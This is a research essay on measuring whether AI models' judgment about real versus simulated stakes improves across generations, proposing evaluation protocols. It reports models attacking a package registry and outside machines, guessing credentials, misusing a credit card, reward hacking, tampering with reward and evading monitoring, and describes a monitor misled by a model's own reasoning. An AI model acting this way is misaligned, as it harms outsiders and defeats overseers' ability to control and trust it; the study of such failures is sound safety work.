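Any model's explanation of its actions can mislead an evaluator. When Anthropic ran its offline monitor on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the activity was permitted. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. An evaluator who excuses harm whenever a model mentions a simulation would make the same mistake. It is safer to score the actions without the reasoning and record the model's stated belief separately.

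UK AISI's recommendation creates an imbalance when combined with the earlier doubt about newer models. Evaluators would count bad behaviour from a model that suspects a simulation, but discount good behaviour from one that suspects a test. This is defensible when deciding whether to release a single model, because wrongly trusting it could harm outsiders, while wrongly doubting it mostly causes delay. But it is a poor rule for measuring a trend, because evaluators would discount nearly all the good behaviour of a model that recognises nearly every test, even if its judgment had improved.

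## Is the trend driven by capability or by targeted training?

Some of the improvement since Mythos 5 is probably real, even after allowing for models that recognise a test. What we should expect from the next model depends on the cause. If the improvement came from more capable models reading evidence better, the problem should shrink as capability grows. If it came from particular kinds of training, it will last only as long as developers continue that training, and it may not extend to situations the training didn't cover.

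Training could have improved the scores in several ways, all of which can happen at once. Developers can reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, which changes what it does without necessarily making it better at interpreting evidence. They can remove flawed tasks that had been rewarding misconduct. They may also have trained the model, deliberately or not, on tasks so similar to the evaluation that a better score is weak evidence of how it behaves on other tasks.

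### Stronger models have not steadily behaved better

In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercise, harm rose and then fell as models got stronger, whereas it should have fallen throughout if capability were the main cause. Opus 4.8 did severe harm in 39% of runs and the stronger Mythos 5 in 82%. The rate dropped to 33% for Mythos 5.1, which beats Mythos 5 on most capability tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model. Mythos 5.1 is also much better at hacking than Opus 5, yet the two did harm at almost the same rate.

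Fresh copies of Mythos 5 showed that it could read the evidence. The internal research model was about as capable, but the two behaved differently when replayed from the same points, and neither was consistently better. Just before the attack on the neighbouring computers, Mythos 5 held back in about 38% of replays and the internal model in almost none. At the later point where a real company's name appeared, the internal model de-escalated more often.

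A weaker model may sometimes do less harm only because it fails at what it attempts. This could make the older models look better behaved than they are, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 39% to 82%. The exercise counted acts that need little skill, such as faking an identity, and another language model simulated the victims.

These comparisons show that capability alone doesn't produce better conduct, but they can't identify which part of the training does, because Anthropic changed many things between models.

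### Two versions of Mythos 5

The closest thing to a controlled experiment comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained during development. The first version's training included a few early alignment environments, which are tasks that reward acceptable conduct. In a typical one, the developer makes an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The second version's training left these environments out.

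Anthropic had doubts about the quality of the early tasks and some weak evidence that they made the model lazier. Version two scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests at the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found version two much more usable, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. It now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. After further experiments, it no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness, and it believes removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad conduct.

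Anthropic later compared the released model with another branch of the same training run. Both started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) midway through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

| Model | Mean biased-reasoning score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
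| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

The scores come from 12 simulated scenarios, including publishing a malicious package to a public registry and attacking machines outside the permitted network. An automated auditor ran the scenarios, and a model graded the reasoning from 1 (most aligned) to 10. One severe case was an argument that publishing a package "isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

The branches shared a starting point, so differences in their earlier training can't explain the gap. After the checkpoint, the released model improved by 1.1 points without the additional tasks, and the other branch improved by 2.4 points with them. We can therefore credit the tasks with at most the difference of 1.3 points, a little over half of the second branch's improvement.

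#### What else could explain the gap

The test sample is small. Anthropic ran each scenario five times per model in its wider comparison, and if it did the same here, each branch had 60 runs. If those runs are independent and individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the difference between branches has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points, so a gap of 1.3 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the five runs of a scenario may give similar scores. If each branch effectively had only 12 independent results, one per scenario, the margin would be about 2 points, which is larger than the gap. Both branches faced the same scenarios, so the result would be firmer if the branch with more alignment environments did better on nearly all of them, but Anthropic gives no scores for individual scenarios.

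Each branch also represents a single training run, a sampling problem that more test runs would not solve. Anthropic dismissed the original difference between versions one and two partly because training runs vary. The same caution applies to a difference that favours the alignment environments.

The branches may also have differed in other ways. Version two omitted the alignment environments, but its rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A model trained to ask fewer questions may proceed when its permission is unclear, so the penalty could have worsened its conduct even if omitting the environments had no effect. Anthropic does not specify whether the branch in the later comparison was version one or a new run with the expanded set of tasks, so this difference may not apply.

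Finally, the experiment measured reasoning, and Anthropic published no attack rates for the branch. A model's score for biased reasoning can be a poor guide to how often it does harm. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning but did severe harm in only 21% of its capture-the-flag runs, about a quarter of Mythos 5's rate. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the training would have prevented the attack on PyPI.

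### A decline with a setback

Anthropic ran the same 12 scenarios on its production models back to the Claude 4 series.

| Model | Mean biased-reasoning score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 | 4.5 to 5.9 | 5 to 7 |
| Mythos Preview | 2.4 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 1 |

Anthropic concludes that its training has progressively reduced biased reasoning. The newest models are clearly the best, but the decline in bias was not steady. Mythos Preview scored well, then its successor, Mythos 5, lost much of the gain despite being more capable. A later developer could cause the same setback by changing the mix of training tasks.

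Alignment environments could explain why Opus 5's average score fell during reinforcement learning, from 4.4 early on to 1.9 midway and 1.7 near the end. They explain Mythos 5.1's scores less easily, because it already averaged 1.9 at the early point and ended at 1.6. Either the environments worked very quickly, or something before reinforcement learning caused most of the improvement. Mythos 5 still scored 5.2 halfway through reinforcement learning, as biased as the older models.

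Anthropic had not been training models to improve this score, because it had not closely tracked biased reasoning before it investigated the incidents. It therefore treats the decline as a side effect of other changes in training, which is more encouraging than an improvement the developer had been aiming for. However, Anthropic chose scenarios in which Mythos 5 and other production models had shown biased reasoning, so models not used in the selection may look somewhat better by comparison.

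A low score could also mean that a model writes down less of its bias. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 controls the contents of its reasoning better than all of the company's earlier models except Mythos Preview, which it sometimes surpasses. Both are among the three models with low scores. There is no evidence that either used this ability to hide bias, and Opus 5, the third model, scored low without standing out for such control. Still, a drop in visible bias would be more convincing alongside a similar drop in harmful conduct. Mythos 5.1 shows that drop in harmful conduct compared with Mythos 5, but not compared with Opus 4.6.

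Monitoring during training would not have predicted these results. Anthropic looked for milder cases, in which a model recognised a constraint and then justified ignoring it. It found them in about 2% to 4% of episodes, with little sign of an increase during any model's training. The most common excuse, in 42% of the flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check the constraint. The excuse that the situation wasn't real appeared in only 0.5%.

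### When almost everything is simulated

Training may have given models a prior, meaning a belief they hold before seeing the evidence, that their surroundings are simulated. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened, illustrates how strong such a belief could become. After n simulated episodes and no real ones, the rule puts the chance that the next episode is real at

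1/(n + 2)

After a million episodes, that is about one in a million. An agent that stops at a 1% probability of real stakes would then need evidence roughly 10,000 times as common in reality as in simulations before stopping. Models don't count episodes in this way, but the example shows how a belief that is accurate throughout training can become dangerous afterwards. The mistake is easier to understand in capture-the-flag exercises, where most of the systems an agent meets are simulated, than in ordinary use, where most are real.

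A model's belief that it is in a simulation does no harm unless the model also learns that a simulation permits conduct it would otherwise avoid. In some of Anthropic's training tasks involving mock websites and applications, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. Models fabricated data, guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts, and justified this by saying that nothing was real. In one case, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket. It had noted that this might be financial misuse, but went ahead because it was in a sandbox.

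About one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes contained this sort of justification for reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. The rates were higher within the groups of tasks where Anthropic found the problem.

| Model | Risky or dishonest acts excused as simulated, late in training | The same, early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.21% | no figure |
| Mythos 5 | 0.14% | 0.65% |
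| Opus 4.6 | 0.089% | no figure |
| Mythos Preview | 0.081% | no figure |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.074% | no figure |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.022% | no figure |

Mythos 5 used the excuse at a high rate early in training, but there are no early figures for the other models to compare it with. Its rate then fell by nearly four-fifths during training. If the tasks had consistently rewarded the excuse, we would expect it to become more common. Opus 5 finished training with a higher rate than Mythos 5 but did far less harm in the capture-the-flag exercise, so the frequency of the excuse in training is a poor guide to a model's later conduct.

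The prior alone can't explain the differences between generations, because all these models trained largely in simulations. The early Opus 4.6 also trained this way, but it never described its surroundings as simulated during its incident. The prior may explain why "this is a simulation" comes so easily to a model looking for a reason to continue, but something else must explain why Mythos 5 relied on it so heavily.

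### Training a model to cheat

Flawed training tasks may be a more direct cause, because they can reward a model for breaking rules. Anthropic tested the effects of such reward hacking by training a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments that models had gamed in training or that reviewers had found could be gamed.

This variant attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before the additional training, and it did not misbehave to the same degree. A general rise in capability can hardly explain such a change within one model.

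The experiment shows that flawed tasks can make a model willing to attack outsiders, but not that they caused the incidents at Anthropic. The variant was trained on a high concentration of flawed tasks, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of the environments in its production mix when it reviewed them in spring 2026, and some of those were merely broken. Mythos 5 never attacked Hugging Face, which also complicates the explanation. If it had learned a weaker form of the variant's fault, we might expect it to have done so at least occasionally.

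That scenario also required less judgment from the model than the real incidents did, because its instructions said that the exercise was a cyber evaluation and that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count. The 38% therefore mostly measures willingness to break a stated rule, and is weak evidence of whether the model can recognise a real target.

#### Did removing flawed tasks help?

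Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April, and restored the environments it had flagged only after fixing them. It believes this clean-up is a major reason its production models avoid the variant's worst behaviour. Cheating rates during training are consistent with that view. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

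However, the clean-up was incomplete, and Mythos 5.1 still trained on flawed tasks. Some showed a login screen without supplying a password and rewarded the model for guessing common ones. Anthropic then tested for this behaviour on tasks without the flaw. Every production Claude model it tried, including Mythos 5.1, looked for or guessed credentials in every run. Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use environments encouraged or allowed gaming, and withdrew them from future training runs. Because Mythos 5.1 had already been trained, the withdrawal cannot explain why it behaves better than Mythos 5.

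The clean-up is also unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's low score, because Anthropic was already training that model in February. The company did roll back three days of that training after noticing signs of reward hacking, which may have helped.

Greater capability could lead to worse conduct unless the developer's checks on training environments also improve. A stronger model can find more ways to cheat in the same task, and training then rewards it for doing so. Anthropic had checked some environments using older models that were too weak to find the flaws. This might be part of the reason Mythos 5 did worse than its weaker predecessors, although Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

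### How close was the training to the test?

Training that rewards a model for accepting failure should help most in tests where accepting failure is the right response. Anthropic's results fit this pattern. Its newest models improved most on the sandbox tasks, which resemble the alignment environments in that a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible. The models showed no such improvement over Opus 4.6 in the capture-the-flag exercise.

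The resemblance limits what we can infer from the improvement about how well models judge real stakes. The improvement still has value, since developers want models to respect a sandbox and training them to do so is sensible. Anthropic tries to keep its alignment tests separate from training by using different tools, prompts and detailed scenario designs, except where it notes otherwise. It says many of the tests cover behaviour that it doesn't directly target, so others may cover behaviour that it does directly target.

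#### OpenAI's clarification

OpenAI faced the same question about GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) reported that the Hugging Face incident had informed its decoy test, and that after the incident OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and strengthened its alignment training. Because the incident influenced both the test and the training, OpenAI may have trained Astra on something close to the test.

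On 9 September, OpenAI clarified which tests in Astra's system card it had built after training. One measures how a model responds when a safety reviewer blocks its command, and another measures how it responds to access errors and policy warnings. Neither could have supplied training material for Astra, so they are better evidence of generalisation (applying what a model learned to new situations) than a test that existed during training.

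OpenAI's assurance about the decoys is narrower. It says that it developed the decoy test after the incident, and that it did not build training tasks with decoys to target the test or reproduce the incident. OpenAI presents the test as a check on whether its penalties for cheating elsewhere carry over to an unfamiliar opportunity to cheat, but it does not say that it built the test after Astra's training had finished.

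If the assurance is right, Astra's perfect record is evidence that it applied a general lesson about cheating to a new situation. The record is weaker evidence of judgment about real stakes, because stealing an answer is cheating whether or not the equipment that holds it is real. The workplace tests are even closer to Astra's training, because OpenAI trains it to take care over consequential actions and to follow rules about when to ask for confirmation.

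#### What a held-out test can show

A held-out test uses material that the developer kept out of training, so a model can't do well on it by memorising the answers. The model may still do well because it practised on the same type of problem, and a test built after training may rest on the same assumptions as the training tasks.

Suppose new training cuts misconduct from 60% to 5% on tasks that state the limits, but only from 40% to 35% on tasks that don't. If 90% of the tasks in a held-out test state the limits, the overall rate falls from 58% to 8%. If only 10% do, it falls from 42% to 32%. The two tests are equally new to the model, but only the second resembles situations where outsiders depend on the model's judgment.

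A model may also have learned something other than what its developer intended. OpenAI gives the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Similarly, a model can learn to do whatever it thinks a grader rewards. It could then do well on a test it had never seen, if it still recognised that it was being graded. OpenAI therefore suggests that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, evaluators treat its results much like those from a contaminated test (one the model saw in training).

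Tests by outsiders are a stronger check because outsiders are less likely to share the developer's assumptions. UK AISI's 100 hacking scenarios are the best example so far. Mythos 5.1 rarely attacked anyone in them, which suggests that Anthropic's training generalised, unless the model was responding to signs that it was being tested. Astra's supply-chain attacks suggest that OpenAI's training on boundaries carried over less well to tasks with unstated limits.

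A test can also become less independent of training over time. Since the incidents, Anthropic has made its capture-the-flag, sandbox and Hugging Face scenarios a standard part of testing before release. This is a sensible precaution, but it lets the company compare versions of a model on these scenarios when deciding which one to release. Even if it never trains on them, choosing the version that scores best on them will tend to make later results weaker evidence of how a model behaves in other situations.

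## How should a test be built so that generations can be compared?

If evaluators reuse the same scenarios, developers can gradually fit their models to them. Writing new scenarios each time avoids this, but then evaluators can't tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the test. A useful series of tests therefore needs some parts that never change and others that no developer has seen. It also needs measures that show which step of a model's judgment has changed.

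Most of the statistical methods for comparing generations are decades old, but AI evaluators have only begun to agree on how to use them. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The protocol below combines established methods, practices that some AI evaluators already follow, and new proposals.

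| Part of the protocol | Status |
|---|---|
| Separate figures for noticing and for harm | Evaluators already record both; combining them in one formula is a proposal |
| Signal detection | Established in psychology and recently applied to language models; applying it to real stakes is a proposal |
| A frozen core of scenarios | Common practice in benchmarks |
| A secret, rotating set | Secret sets are in use; rotating them in step with model releases is a proposal |
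| Older models rerun beside each new one | Done within single studies; doing it in every round is a proposal |
| Equal tools and budgets | Accepted in principle, often missed in practice |
| Versioned graders that score conduct without the model's reasoning | Partly in use; making it a rule is a proposal |
| Statistics that allow for clustered runs | Established, but often neglected in AI testing |
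| Training branches, matched models and unseen domains | Used occasionally; making them a standing part of the test is a proposal |
| Ordinary tasks | Established in tests for excessive refusal; including them here is a proposal |

### Splitting the harm rate

Suppose every run contains a reality cue. Let n be the share of runs in which the model notices it, x the share of those runs in which it then does harm, and y the share of the other runs in which it does harm. Its overall harm rate is

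n × x + (1 − n) × y

Two invented models show why evaluators should publish all three figures and not just the total.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the cue | 50% | 90% |
| Does harm after noticing | 0% | 40% |
| Does harm without noticing | 80% | 40% |
| **Overall harm rate** | **40%** | **40%** |

Model A always stops when it notices a cue, but it misses half of them. If its successor noticed 90% of cues and was otherwise the same, the harm rate would fall to 8%. Model B's harm rate would stay at 40% even if it noticed every cue, because it acts the same way whether or not it notices.

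Evaluators can divide a change between generations in the same way. If an older model notices the real stakes in 50% of runs, and does harm in 20% of those runs and 80% of the others, its overall harm rate is 50%. If its successor notices in 80% of runs, and does harm in 10% of those and 70% of the others, its overall rate is 22%. Noticing rose by 30 points, and the gap between the harm rates with and without noticing averages 60 points across the two models, so better noticing accounts for 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 of the 28 points of improvement. The fall in the harm rate when the model notices accounts for 6.5 points, and the fall when it doesn't accounts for 3.5, with each fall weighted by the average share of runs it applies to.

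The split is only useful if the model notices the stakes before it causes harm. A model that deletes a database and then remarks that the company looks real has not shown restraint. One workable rule is to place the cue at a fixed step and count noticing only if it happens within the next five actions and before any harmful one.

Models also differ in how much of what they notice they write down. Evaluators should therefore copy each run at the same step and question the copy about the stakes, while the original run continues undisturbed. If a newer model mentions the stakes less often than its predecessor but its copies give the same answers, the change is probably in what the model writes rather than in what it recognises.

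Even then, a low x does not prove that noticing prevents harm, because careful reasoning may produce both the noticing and the restraint. Evaluators can check this by randomly assigning reality cues and matched simulation cues and comparing the harm under each. If the reality cue increases noticing but does not change the harm, as happened when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its malicious package, then noticing is not what prevents harm.

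### Better perception or a lower bar?

A model's noticing rate can rise simply because it has started to call everything real. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer reports one of them. Here, calling the surroundings real after a reality cue is a hit, and doing so after a matched simulation cue is a false alarm. The two measures are

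d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1.) Sensitivity, d′, is zero for a model that says "real" equally often after both kinds of cue. The criterion, c, is positive for a model that is reluctant to say "real" and negative for one that says it readily.

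| Invented model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 8% | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| Successor with a lower bar | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Successor with better perception | 80% | 8% | 2.25 | 0.28 |

Both successors recognise 80% of the reality cues, so a test without simulation cues would give them the same score. But the one with the lower threshold for answering "real" gives that answer more often than the older model without being any better at telling real situations from simulated ones.

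That may still make it safer. In this theory, e raised to the power d′ × c gives the likelihood ratio at which a model switches to answering "real". The older model needs evidence about 2.7 times as common in real surroundings as in simulated ones. The successor with the lower threshold needs a ratio of only 0.8, so it answers "real" even when the evidence slightly favours a simulation. That is a sensible policy if a mistake would do a hundred times more harm than finishing the task would do good, but the successor mistakes 30% of simulations for reality, compared with 8% for the older model.

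The distinction matters for a trend because a developer may be able to shift a model's criterion without improving its sensitivity, and could shift it back in the next release. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 44 open models could judge if a tool would help or harm in a given situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models. The criterion did not vary consistently with size, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of neutral. The researchers also shifted the criterion by adding a pattern to a model's activations, and could then train the shift into the weights, with no significant change in sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that the effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model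 to follow requests, also appeared as a shift in criterion.

#### Making the measures comparable

A criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test, so two tests can give different values for the same model. Dong and colleagues avoided this by giving each question a score for how strongly the evidence favours acting, then fitting a curve to the model's answers. The slope of the curve measures sensitivity, and the point where it crosses 50% gives the criterion. Evaluators could do the same for real stakes, using cues of known strength. But the curve may be closer to a step, because the models in that study responded to whether the evidence favoured acting and hardly at all to how strongly it did.

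Perfect scores cause another problem, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction adds half a hit and one trial, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could spot AI teammates. With this correction, ten hits out of ten give a z of 1.69 and a hundred out of a hundred give 2.58, so a model can seem more perceptive just because it had more runs. Evaluators should keep the number of runs equal and include some cues that are hard to read. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), every model had a perfect hit rate in one experiment, and the differences in d′ came only from false alarms.

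Signal detection also penalises a model for noticing unplanned faults in a sealed simulation. A model that reads a planted certificate correctly but spots a fault elsewhere will say "simulated", and the scorer will record a miss. If newer models find more of these faults, their d′ could fall even as their perception improves. Evaluators should mark the runs in which a model cites an unplanned fault and report the results with and without them. Including a real website, with its owner's consent, would reduce this problem.

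### Frozen scenarios and secret ones

The frozen core is a set of scenarios that stay identical for every generation, including their instructions, files, cues and permissions. Evaluators should choose these scenarios before seeing how the models behave, or base the choice on several models from different developers. UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows how much selection can matter. To study the model's reasoning more closely, the institute picked the 10 of its 100 scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs (52%) on that subset, compared with 29% of all runs, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. Such a subset can help explain why a model attacks, but using it to compare Astra with other models would be unfair to Astra.

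A frozen core of test items becomes less useful as it becomes better known, so evaluators also need a secret set, part of which they replace for each generation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST opened a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its data from developers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends that independent bodies hold such material under controlled access.

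UK AISI published the opening states of five of its scenarios as examples, which helps other researchers but means those five can no longer be used in a secret set. Running a scenario on a developer's servers also reveals it to the developer, unless the developer has agreed not to keep the transcripts or train on them. Testers could reasonably replace a third of the secret set in each round and publish the retired scenarios.

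New scenarios may be harder or easier than old ones, so evaluators have to run an older model on them too. The invented figures below show what evaluators can learn from the comparison.

| Harm rate | Frozen core | New secret scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 42% |
| Newer model | 10% | 30% |
| Improvement | 30 points | 12 points |

The older model does about equally badly on both sets, so they seem similarly difficult. The newer model's extra 18 points on the frozen core then probably come from familiarity. It may have trained on similar material, or it may recognise a published test. Either way, 12 points is the better estimate of how much its conduct has improved.

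### When the test changes by itself

If an automated auditor acts out part of a scenario, two models that start from the same fixed description soon face different situations. In the Astra tests, UK AISI instructed its auditor to look for moments when the tested model spotted an inaccuracy, then go back and produce a better response. This makes the simulation more realistic, but the auditor repairs more of it for a model that often spots inaccuracies than for one that rarely does.

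Improvements to the test can look like changes in the model. UK AISI substantially improved the simulation between the test that gave the 12% attack rate in Astra's system card and the later one that gave 29%. The institute says its results for scenarios without an opening summary are not comparable with its main results, partly because those scenarios lacked some of the improvements.

For the frozen core, evaluators should use working machines or fixed responses wherever they can. If they need a model to play a person, they can use one whose weights they hold, so that nobody else can update or withdraw it. When they have to change the auditor, they should run the same older model under both versions. Suppose the older model does harm in 40% of runs with the old auditor and 55% with the new one, and its successor does harm in 50% with the new one. The successor has improved slightly, because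 its 50% should be compared with the 55% measured under the same auditor. Comparing it with the original 40% would wrongly suggest a decline.

Evaluators can run new tests on an older model only while it is available. Once the developer retires it, they can regrade its old transcripts but can't collect new ones. They could still compare it with later models indirectly, by comparing each model with its immediate predecessor and adding up the differences, but the errors would accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the total across four comparisons has a standard error of 8 points. It would be better for developers to keep a few older models available to evaluators for several years. Evaluators should also include the same open-weight model in every round, since they can store a copy indefinitely.

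An older model that behaves badly is especially worth keeping, because, as Kaur points out, a clean result means little unless the same procedure can detect the fault in a model known to have it. Mythos 5 could be that model. If its attack rate in a frozen set dropped from 60% to 30% between rounds, the drop would have to come from a change in the test, since the model would be the same.

#### Equal budgets

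The same limits can give models different opportunities. UK AISI limited each run of its 100 scenarios to 200 auditor turns and one million tokens of context. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 reasoned at much greater length than the other models and hit the token limit in 153 of 200 runs. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs but tried to influence a human reviewer in only 6%, whereas other models that did the first usually went on to do the second. Its 8% rate of attempting to deliver malicious code may therefore be an underestimate. The turn limit also affected models unequally. In runs that used all 200 auditor turns, Astra typically got 146 turns and Mythos 5 typically got 196.

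UK AISI found that raising the computing budget changes how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. Evaluators should keep the tools, instructions, reasoning effort and number of available actions the same for every model, then add a second condition with a much larger budget. They should also publish the share of runs that have led to harm by the 50th, 100th and 200th action. Readers could then compare models at a point that all of them reached, without counting a run that ended early as safe.

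### Grading without the model's account

A grader's mistakes matter more as harm becomes rarer. For example, a grader might catch 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harm falls from 40% to 2%, the measured rate falls from 39% to 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the flags at the lower rate are mistakes. When the rate is low, people should therefore check every flagged run and a random sample of the others.

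Having the same grader rate an item again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings on one benchmark. A different grader, preferably from another developer, would add more. UK AISI used Opus 5 as both the auditor and the grader in its 100 scenarios, and Opus 5 was also one of the eight models under test. There is no sign that this distorted the ranking, but a second grader would have shown whether it did. UK AISI has described a statistical model that can estimate how much of a score comes from the choice of grader.

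Graders need version numbers, like the rest of the test. When evaluators change the grading model or its instructions, they should regrade the stored transcripts of older models. A grader that works on one generation may fail on the next. UK AISI's tools sometimes missed Astra's statements that its environment was simulated, because its reasoning read so differently from that of earlier models. These misses would have made Astra seem less suspicious of the simulation than it was. The institute got better results by having the grader assess each message and block of reasoning separately.

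The most serious risk is that a grader accepts the tested model's description of its surroundings, as Anthropic's monitor did in the PyPI incident. One grader should therefore score conduct from the commands and their results alone. A second grader, who isn't told how the run ended, should score noticing from the reasoning. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the evidence linked the software maintainer to the exercise, they gave the grader only the commands and results, told it to ignore the agent's own claims, and asked how much more or less likely each result would be if there were a link.

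A conduct grader also needs facts that the tested model may lack, such as which systems belong to the exercise and what the operator has permitted. Evaluators should write these facts into a fixed key for each scenario. Otherwise the grader has to infer them from the transcript and can make the same mistake as the model it is grading.

### A thousand runs can be worth forty

Restarting a model 50 times from one decision point gives 50 answers to much the same question. Anthropic acknowledged this in its study of Mythos 5, noting that more samples from the same actions would add little precision because they "highly correlate". The standard correction for clustered results divides the number of runs, N, by a design effect:

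effective sample = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of runs from each decision point or scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs from the same point are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always end the same way. The table compares two ways of using 1,000 runs on a model with a 40% harm rate, assuming ρ is 0.5.

| Design | Effective sample | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 decision points, 50 runs each | 39 | ±15 points |
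| 200 decision points, 5 runs each | 333 | ±5 points |
| Either design, wrongly treated as independent | 1,000 | ±3 points |

More repeats at the same 20 points would never raise the effective sample above 40, the number of points divided by ρ. With the same ρ, a replay study with three recordings would have an effective sample of at most six, however many times its researchers restarted the models.

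The value of 0.5 for ρ is a plausible guess. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 for agents answering GAIA questions, which require reasoning and tool use. Those correlations are for right and wrong answers, and misconduct may cluster differently, so evaluators should estimate ρ from their own runs. For a fixed number of runs, they should also add scenarios before repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with a correlation somewhat higher than 0.5, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks run 40 times each.

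The correction matters when the claim is about similar situations in general, as any claim about a trend in judgment must be. Someone who only wants to know how often Mythos 5 continues from one particular point can treat every restart as a new observation. NIST's statistical guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar ones, as ExecutiveGov reports. It also shows how to separate the variation that comes from differences between test items.

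An adaptive auditor also produces clustered results, because it bases each attempt on the last. Under Kaur's rule, a campaign of such attempts counts as one trial, however many it includes. An auditor that rewinds a conversation six times until a model misbehaves has therefore produced one result. To get another independent result, it has to start again without any memory of what worked.

#### Pairs and zeros

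Running both models on the same scenarios makes differences easier to detect, because hard scenarios are hard for both. Suppose an older model does harm in 40 of 100 scenarios and its successor in 28. If the two sets of runs were unrelated, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But suppose the runs are paired by scenario, and only the older model did harm in 16 scenarios and only the newer one in 4. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such pairs, uses only the 20 scenarios where the models differed and gives a probability of about 1.4%.

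A score of zero also needs a margin of error. When N independent runs contain no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of UK AISI's scenarios. If those runs were independent, the upper limit would be 1%, but they covered only 100 scenarios, with three runs each. If the three runs of a scenario always ended alike, the limit would be 3%. The correct limit is probably between the two. Kaur calculates that to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, evaluators would need even more runs, about 3,700 independent trials per model.

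### Comparisons that separate causes

A score can improve because the new model is more capable, was trained differently or recognises the test. Ordinary releases change all three at once, so evaluators need some comparisons in which most of them stay fixed.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Branches of one model, with and without a type of training | Everything before the split | The training changed the model's conduct |
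| Different models with equal capability | Measured skill | Something other than skill is responsible |
| One model with more or less room to reason | The training | Reasoning ability affects judgment |
| Familiar and unseen domains | The model | The training has not fully generalised |

Only a developer can supply training branches. Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5 had one training run per branch. If harm rates vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7. Averaging three runs per branch would reduce that to about 4. The developer should also measure how often each branch does harm in the frozen core.

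It would be better to match models on the skills the task requires than on a general capability score, because two models with the same score may differ in how well they recognise signs that a situation is real. The relevant skills are judging pieces of evidence one at a time and carrying out technical work that is clearly permitted. If two models are equal on both skills but one does far more harm, a lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

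Evaluators can test a single model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning might help the model interpret the evidence, or it might give the model more opportunity to construct an excuse. Evaluators should allow the same number of actions in each condition so that more reasoning doesn't also bring more chances to do harm.

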